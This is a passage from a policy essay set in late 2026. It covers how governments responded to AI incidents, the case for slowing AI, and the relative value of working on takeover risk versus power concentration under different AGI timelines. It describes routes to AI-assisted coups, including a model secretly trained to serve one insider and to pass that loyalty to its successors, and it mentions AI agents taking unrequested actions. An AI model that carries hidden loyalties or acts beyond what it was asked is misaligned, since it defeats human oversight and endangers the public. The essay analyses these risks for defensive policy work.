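- In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, passes on a Financial Times report that voter surveys linked the result partly to worries about AI and data centres. Transformer's analysis of the elections was more cautious and found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races.
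- Trump called the risks a "hoax" in September. By early November, according to Reuters, he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation.
- In Britain, the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use the country's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Governments would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

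Very little of this had become law by early December. Trump's change of tone did not commit him to any rule, and a new Congress that wants strong legislation will still need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Waiting for other countries could mean a long delay, given that talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years, although a short list of principles is easier to agree on than a treaty.

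The quickest formal response to the summer's incidents came under a law that already existed. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and the AI Office sent companies its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Possible penalties include restrictions on a model and fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far, the shocks have led governments to use existing powers more than to create new ones, though five months is too short to rule out new laws, which may come in 2027.

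The shocks have also drawn attention to one danger, models that misbehave. The proposals before Congress that Parekh lists include a federal agency to police models, compulsory kill switches and a ban on AI that exceeds human abilities. These all respond to that danger, but none would replace lost taxes on wages or help a court with a flood of claims. The slow fall in labour's share of income has produced no single event to match the Hugging Face breach, so there is least reason to hope that shocks will prompt governments to act on the gradual failures that most need early warning.

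### Using AI inside government

Governments could try to keep up by using AI themselves. Some already do, though the evidence is mostly individual examples rather than measured gains. Transformer's round-up of news from early 2026 mentions US border officials using AI to summarise documents and immigration officials using it to screen job applicants. The acting head of the US cybersecurity agency reportedly set off security alarms by uploading sensitive files to ChatGPT.

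The most relevant example is the US Department of Transportation, which was using Google's Gemini to draft safety regulations. "We don't need the perfect rule," its general counsel said, according to ProPublica. "We want good enough." Using AI this way would produce more drafts, but an American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer the important ones, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is poor. People who oppose a rule can also use AI to write longer comments and better lawsuits. A badly drafted rule could therefore take longer overall, and an uncaught mistake in a transport safety rule can kill people.

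How much AI can speed up a whole process depends on how much of the work it can take over. Suppose drafting and analysis take up two years of a ten-year reform and AI does them ten times as fast. They would then take about two and a half months, but the whole reform would still take 8.2 years, so s is only about 1.2. To double the speed of the whole process, AI would have to do about 56% of the work ten times as fast. For the AI Act, much of the time went on bargaining between governments and parties, on standards committees that had to agree, and on waiting periods written into the law. AI could help the committees most, because their task is technical and they missed their deadline.

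AI could also widen the gap between executives and legislatures. A minister can order a department to start using AI next week. A parliament can use it to summarise bills, but its members still have to decide what they want and vote. If departments produce ten times as many rules and legislators can check only twice as many, legislators will oversee a smaller share of the government's work. Giving committees and auditors the same tools as the departments they supervise would reduce this problem, though their members would have no more time to make decisions.

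Deliberation tools try to speed up agreement. The best known is Pol.is, which Weyl and colleagues describe as part of Taiwan's response to the protests of 2014. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for "bridging statements" that win support in groups that otherwise disagree. This lets a ministry hear from thousands of people and find possible compromises without first holding months of hearings. Community Notes on the social network X uses a similar idea, showing notes that correct a post only if people who usually disagree find them helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that these notes roughly halve the resharing of the posts they appear on.

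That is good evidence that software can find agreement between opposed groups, but not that governments will act on it. A bridging statement doesn't bind anyone, and on some issues, such as who should pay for lost wages, the groups may not agree on anything useful. The experts Ojanen and colleagues questioned wanted more citizen participation in European AI policy but thought it unlikely. AI could also undermine these tools by letting one person pose as thousands of participants. Weyl and colleagues propose digital credentials that prove someone is a unique human without revealing who they are. A government would have to issue and protect these credentials before it could rely on online consultation, and that reform would also take time.

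### Slowing AI to buy time

The other way to close the gap is to delay AI. If governments or companies delay AGI or the transition that follows by D years, an institution is too late only if

L/s > P + W + D

Take the earlier illustration in which an institution needs ten years and has five. The delay it requires depends on how much it can speed up:

| Speed-up (s) | Time needed | Delay required (D) |
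|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 8.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 6.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 5 years | None |

Speeding up institutions and delaying AI work best together, since a modest speed-up greatly reduces the delay required. Unlike reforming institutions one at a time, a delay gives all of them more time, including those whose weaknesses nobody has noticed. It also gives alignment researchers more time, which especially helps with work that has to happen in sequence. People who rank alignment first and people who rank institutions first can therefore both support a slowdown.

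Critics reply that a slowdown would need institutions that don't exist. A worldwide limit on AI would require governments to agree on it, check that others comply and punish those that don't. If that takes ten years and AGI is two years away, the agreement will come too late. Two governments or a few companies could reach an arrangement much faster than a treaty, but they would still have to trust one another. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing.

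If one country slows down alone, others may catch up. Nextgov's report on the June order notes that Chinese models anyone could download were starting to match leading American ones at hacking. In the same report, the head of a security company complained that the controls restricted only the organisations that needed the models to test their own systems. A country with a large lead has less reason to worry about rivals catching up, because it can give up some of that lead to work on safety and still be first. But slowing down alone gives less protection against dangers that come from widespread use, because a rival's model does the same damage.

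A slowdown has other drawbacks. People wait longer for medicines and other benefits. Computing power may keep accumulating during a pause in training, so progress could jump when the pause ends. And governments may waste the time. The EU's postponement gives the standards organisations at least 16 more months, which will help only if they finish the standards. A delay without a plan could leave institutions as unprepared as before, while AI companies become richer and harder to regulate.

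Enforcing the slowdown also brings back the problem of executive power. The June order in effect slowed one company for 18 days, and the government imposed it in secret. A longer slowdown on the same terms would let officials decide which companies may develop the most powerful technology in the world. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting conditions in advance for restarting development and applying them to every developer.

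Governments are currently unlikely to agree to a long slowdown. Asked in Britain's House of Lords in early 2026 about an international moratorium on superintelligence, the minister answered that leading in AI would keep the country safest. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. There is more support for monitoring. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries backed an international body to watch over AI safety, with the EU's support. Such a body would not itself slow AI development, but it could make a later slowdown easier by building up a staff of inspectors and a set of shared measurements.

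Shorter delays are already happening. OpenAI paused training twice between July and late September while it and others investigated thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. An American executive order from June sets up a voluntary scheme that lets the government see some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Thirty days may be enough for engineers to fix a flaw in a bank's software. But the EU needed eight months just to postpone part of a law, so a delay would have to last years to help legislatures, and no major government has proposed one that long.

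## Which structural problems need work before AGI, and does it pay off?

Governments cannot rebuild every institution in a few years, so anyone who expects AGI soon has to choose which problems to work on first. Early work on a problem makes sense if waiting would make the problem much harder to solve and the work can be finished in time to matter.

### What can wait for better AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that people should leave some work for later. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than chemists do, searching by hand today helps patients only until that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late, though they would like a few people to build up expertise.

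Other dangers could arrive before the AI that might help address them. AI may be able to disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to govern that disruption. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the risk of people using AI to seize power to come before the risk of an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI systems to take over a country with help from people who already have some power there.

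Some opportunities also close early. States are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Similarly, if AGI arrives in 2029, most politicians in office will have been elected in 2028 or earlier, and even excellent AI advice won't change who they are.

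The most unusual of their reasons is that people bargain differently before they know who will win. A country that thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything after superintelligence might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of an enormous fortune is worth much more to it than the last. The United States and China could therefore both gain by agreeing in advance that the winner will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Once one has won, it has no reason to offer such a deal. Similarly, nearly everyone in a country might support a rule against a small group seizing the government, but only before it becomes clear who could be in that group.

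This bargain requires each side to believe it might lose, because a government confident of winning has less reason to sign. The agreement also has to bind the winner after it has become far stronger than the loser. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but it doesn't show that negotiations would succeed.

People can also influence how soon AI helps and what kind of advice it gives. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. Developers also have to decide what a model should do if its instructions conflict. For example, a government might tell a model to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who might order something that appears unconstitutional. Developers' rules for today's models could carry over to much more capable ones.

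*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay from November 2025, objects that many of these problems are too hard to solve in the time left. The problems it covers include gradual disempowerment, AI welfare, permanent mass unemployment and moral error. Some comparable philosophical problems have seen little progress in 300 years. AI may not help in time either, because it will probably become good at AI research before philosophy. The essay concludes that pausing AI is the best answer, but expresses doubt that a pause is achievable.

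One reader replied that most of the problems on the list look soluble, and that some are really questions of governance. This seems right for preventing a coup, which doesn't require a complete theory of justice. People may be able to postpone decisions that depend on the harder questions. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now. Governments could sign it without knowing who should own the stars, and use better AI to think about that later.

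### What people could undo

Delay does the most harm where people can't reverse the result. Someone who loses a job to AI loses income and perhaps a career. A government can make up much of the income later if it still has the money and is still accountable to the unemployed, but otherwise the loss becomes permanent.

| Problem | Could people undo it later? | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
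| Job loss | Mostly, through later payments, though not the lost years | A state that can raise revenue and that voters still control |
| Courts or benefits offices with too many cases | Mostly, by hiring staff and reopening cases | Records and a right of appeal |
| Gradual disempowerment | Early on, while people still have leverage | Rights and income that don't depend on being needed |
| Seizure of power with AI | Probably not | Limits on who can command AI systems |
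| Lasting lock-in of one group's values | Perhaps never | Agreements that keep the decision open |

A government can do much of the work on the problems in the first two rows after the harm appears. It can't do this for a seizure of power, because the people who caused the damage would be the ones who had to repair it.

An AI-run regime would have little to fear from strikes and uprisings. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, gives two more reasons why it might last longer than earlier dictatorships: AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and if one regime controlled the whole world, no foreign rival could bring it down.

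Some harms fall between these categories. AI might make a few people extremely rich. A later government could reverse this with taxes, unless those people had used their money to gain control of that government. A useful test for any structural problem is therefore whether it damages people's ability to correct mistakes. For instance, tax reform can wait longer than protecting elections, because a country with fair elections can still reform its taxes.

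### How a small group could seize power

Large undertakings have always required many people, some of whom might refuse to take part. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. AI could let a small group do work on that scale without having to persuade others to join.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 report for Forethought on coups carried out with AI. They identified three main routes:

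- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve his interests while it appears to behave normally. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and a government later buys them for its army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use it before others can catch up.

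A coup might not require control of every weapon. In several historical cases, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Greenblatt's claim that aligned AI would keep people in control does little to address this risk, because the people in control could include a coup leader.

In a fast takeoff, such a seizure is more likely than slow erosion. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when it automates its research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The few people who direct the leading models could use that advantage before most firms and ministries had replaced any staff with AI. Outsiders would also have to use much weaker models to check the new ones for secret loyalties.

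Power could still concentrate through wealth and influence in a slow takeoff, even though rivals have time to catch up and governments have time to notice. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that automates its research in 2029 and obtains three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing AI. By 2035, Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options and filter what other members see. Apex's executives could seize power openly but don't need to. In this story, the company gets its lead from a fast takeoff, then uses it to gain political control gradually over several years.

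A coup is not inevitable. Today's politicians, companies and voters would mostly lose from one, so they have reason to resist it. AI research might not accelerate enough to give anyone a large lead. Would-be dictators might fear that misaligned AI would turn on them, so progress on alignment could make a coup more attractive.

Preventing one kind of coup can make another easier. For example, stricter government oversight of AI companies limits what their executives can do but may give officials more control over the same systems. Concentrated power could reduce some dangers, since a single developer would have no rivals to race and fewer people would have access to AI that can design weapons. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether it would raise or lower other AI risks overall, partly because competition to become that single developer could make the race worse.

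### Measuring the payoff

Working on an urgent problem may still be a poor use of effort if there is no time to solve it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to compare leverage, meaning how much good people could do, across three timelines. In these, AI might fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Under some definitions, AGI would come later than this.

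Forethought separates two kinds of work. For work to prevent an AI takeover,

benefit = (reduction in takeover risk) × (value of the future without a takeover)

For work to improve a future in which no takeover occurs, such as preventing coups,

benefit = (increase in the value of that future) × (chance of avoiding a takeover)

Reforming institutions and preventing an AI takeover are each worth more if the other succeeds. A takeover would make the reforms worthless, and preventing one is worth less if a dictator then rules the world.

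To compare the value of a future without a takeover, Forethought estimates the chance that it becomes nearly as good as possible. That chance is the product of four probabilities, each assuming that the previous steps went well:

1. Power does not become extremely concentrated, with fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources.
2. The world avoids other catastrophes, such as a major war or an engineered pandemic.
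3. Enough of the people with influence have values that would lead somewhere good if they thought them through.
4. People do think them through, without fixing their values too early, and groups with different values manage to cooperate.

The note's two authors, whom it identifies as Mia and Will, made separate estimates. Mia's estimate of power concentration starts with the chance that either the United States or China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. For 2027 she puts this at 85% for the United States and 10% for China. She then guesses a 22% risk of a coup if the United States leads and a 50% risk of extreme concentration if China does:

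0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237

The risk is therefore about 24%. Her inputs for the other dates give the following totals.

| AI research automated by the end of | American lead × risk | Chinese lead × risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% × 22% = 18.7% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 23.7% |
| 2035 | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 35% × 7% = 2.5% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 27.5% |

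Longer timelines make an American coup much less likely, because takeoff is probably slower and institutions are better prepared. But Mia also expects China to have a better chance of leading by 2045, which cancels the improvement. If the risk under Chinese leadership were 20% instead of 50%, the totals would be about 21%, 12% and 12%, and short timelines would clearly be the most dangerous.

Forethought rounds the 2045 risk down to 25% in its final calculation. In each cell below, Mia's figure comes first and Will's second.

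| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Successful reflection and cooperation | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 / 0.044 | 0.275 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

Mia values a future without a takeover 31% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 75% more than on the 2045 one. The 75% uses a corrected product for 2045, because her four factors multiply to about 0.157 and the note prints 0.14, which would make the gap 93%. Will's factors make such a future worth 56% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 62% more than on the 2045 one.

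Will and Mia both say these numbers are guesses. They describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked the timelines differently on another day. Will's estimate of the chance of good enough values is less than a third of Mia's on every timeline. Their agreement that 2035 looks best is weak evidence, because they worked on the note together.

The table still shows what drives the result. Extreme concentration of power changes the product by less than a tenth between any two dates. The guesses about values and reflection, which are the hardest to check, change it more. This is partly because both authors count less extreme concentration, such as rule by a hundred people, under values.

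### Why the result cuts against the inference

Forethought finds that work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years. By Mia's figures, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have to reduce it by about 1.3 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. By Will's figures, they would have to reduce it by about 1.6 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve these larger reductions, but donors probably can't, because new projects and researchers could not absorb tens of billions of dollars that quickly.

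Forethought finds that efforts to improve a future without a takeover have the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more. It expects a takeover to be less likely on a longer timeline, so the improvement is more likely to matter. As an invented example, suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% if AI automates its own research in 2027 and 85% if it does so in 2045. The same improvement to institutions would be worth about 1.4 times as much on the longer timeline.

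Short timelines can make structural problems more severe and still make work on them less rewarding. On Forethought's model, someone who used to expect AGI in 2045 and now expects it in 2027 has a reason to shift effort towards preventing a takeover rather than towards institutions, at least if they can do that work now.

The conclusion is tentative, because Forethought doesn't know whether people could improve institutions more on short or long timelines. A longer timeline would give them more knowledge, money and colleagues. If the community working on these problems grew by 10 to 25% a year, it would be about two to six times as large after eight years. But people worried about AI risk currently have influence through their close ties to the leading companies, and over a longer timeline they could lose it if governments took over development or Chinese companies took the lead.

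The chance of avoiding a takeover matters less to someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed. If that chance is 95% on the short timeline and 98% on the long one, the longer timeline is only about 3% better on this count. The decision then depends almost entirely on how much people could improve institutions on each timeline, which Forethought leaves open.

Leverage also leaves out how likely each timeline is, and people need both numbers to decide what to do. If work is 1.4 times as valuable on the 2045 timeline but the 2027 timeline is three times as likely, work aimed at 2027 still has about twice the expected benefit.

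Forethought's model is also limited as a guide to ordinary public policy, because it counts only futures that are close to the best possible. Ten years of mass unemployment followed by a full recovery would reduce the future's value in this model only by making one of the four failures more likely, while a labour minister would reasonably give those years much more weight.

### Coups are different from other structural problems

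Forethought's general result covers everything from preventing coups to improving public debate, but its own figures for coups in the United States support the opposite conclusion. In Mia's estimate, such coups account for 18.7 percentage points of risk in 2027 but only 2.5 in 2045. Cutting this risk by a fifth on the short timeline would therefore remove 3.7 points, more than eliminating it on the long one.

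Including the other parts of the model changes the comparison little. With Mia's remaining factors and the invented 60% and 85% chances of avoiding a takeover, a 14% cut in the American coup risk in 2027 does as much good as eliminating it in 2045. The longer timeline would offer more leverage only if people were almost powerless on the short one.

The risk under Chinese leadership rises instead, from 5 points in 2027 to 25 in 2045. Building a community of AI safety researchers in China takes many years, and Forethought thinks this work is more valuable if AGI is further away. Two projects to prevent concentrated power can therefore suit different timelines. Someone who expects AGI very soon has good reason to work on who commands American AI systems, but much less reason to start a twenty-year programme to improve political culture.

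### Few people work on it

A neglected problem may offer easier gains, because nobody has yet done the obvious things. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on many other AI risks. As of 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI from causing extreme concentration of power, and fewer who did so full time. The only public round of grants it knew of was worth $4 million.

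Forethought's model gives one way to compare the two kinds of work on the same timeline. The overall chance of a nearly best future is the chance of avoiding a takeover times the chance of avoiding extreme concentration times the other factors. If the first chance is 60% (the invented figure again) and the second is Mia's 76%, reducing the risk of concentration by about 1.3 percentage points does as much good as reducing the risk of takeover by one, so work on concentration has only a small disadvantage per point.

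If each 10% increase in the number of researchers brings the same benefit whatever the field's size, one more person would achieve 25 times as much in a field of 40 as in a field of 1,000, which would easily make up for the handicap. But this assumes that the two problems are equally easy to make progress on. A field may have few people because others overlooked it, or because nobody knows what to do. 80,000 Hours thinks both are partly true of AI-driven power concentration. It ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but advises most people to keep it in mind without working on it directly, because there are few jobs and badly executed plans could backfire.

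Neglect is also a weaker reason to work on other structural problems. Labour economists and finance ministries already study job loss, even if few of them plan for AGI. Courts, journalists and legislators already work against ordinary abuses of power. The most neglected dangers are those that existing institutions have never faced, such as an army whose software secretly obeys one executive.

### Quick measures and slow ones

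As of December 2026, Forethought's earliest date is about a year away. If fully automated research begins then, even a measure that takes two or three years would come too late to influence who controls the first such research. The measure could still help if the dangerous period lasted longer or AI arrived later. The table compares measures that MacAskill and Moorhouse, 80,000 Hours and Forethought discuss. The times are rough guesses guided by how long similar decisions have taken.

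| Measure | Who has to act | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a model in its written rules to refuse to help with a coup | One AI company | Weeks or months |
| Tighten security against staff who tamper with training | One AI company | Months |
| Put limits on misuse into a government's contract for AI | A company and a ministry | Months to a year |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Companies and outside auditors | Months to start, longer to do reliably |
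| Protect employees who report wrongdoing | A legislature | One to three years |
| Spread AI data centres across more democracies | Companies, power suppliers and governments | Several years |
| Help junior politicians rise to national office | Parties and voters | Ten years or more |
| Agree on rules for resources in space | Most of the world's governments | Years to decades |

The quickest measures need the fewest people to agree, which also makes them the easiest to reverse. A company can take an afternoon to add a rule that its model must not help with coups, and an executive planning one could delete the rule just as quickly. The rule is still useful if it forces the executive to involve more people. Outside auditors might notice that the model had changed, and an engineer ordered to remove the rule might report it. Whistleblower protection would make such a report more likely, so the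 rule works better if legislators also start on that protection, which takes longer to put in place.

Nobody knows whether audits would find a loyalty that a skilled insider had tried to hide, especially in a model more capable than the ones the auditors use. A company could learn fairly quickly whether audits deserve much trust by having one team train a hidden loyalty into a small model and another team look for it.

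Some preparation requires no new law or institution. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing now on an event that would mark the start of very rapid progress, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without such a trigger, each advance may look too small to justify a response. A government could decide beforehand what to do when the trigger is reached, such as briefing the legislature or giving auditors access to AI companies' internal models. It would still need reliable information from the companies to know when that had happened.

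Slow measures keep some of their value under uncertainty, but how much depends heavily on whose forecast one accepts. The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which expects AGI later than many forecasters do, imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI before 2040. If a reform takes until 2040 and helps only if it is finished before AGI, someone who accepts the panel's figure should count about 80% of its value. Someone with shorter timelines, who puts the chance at 80%, should count only 20%. A slow reform can still be worth starting in the second case, but to beat a quick measure that takes the same effort and is certain to finish in time, its benefit would have to be more than five times as large.
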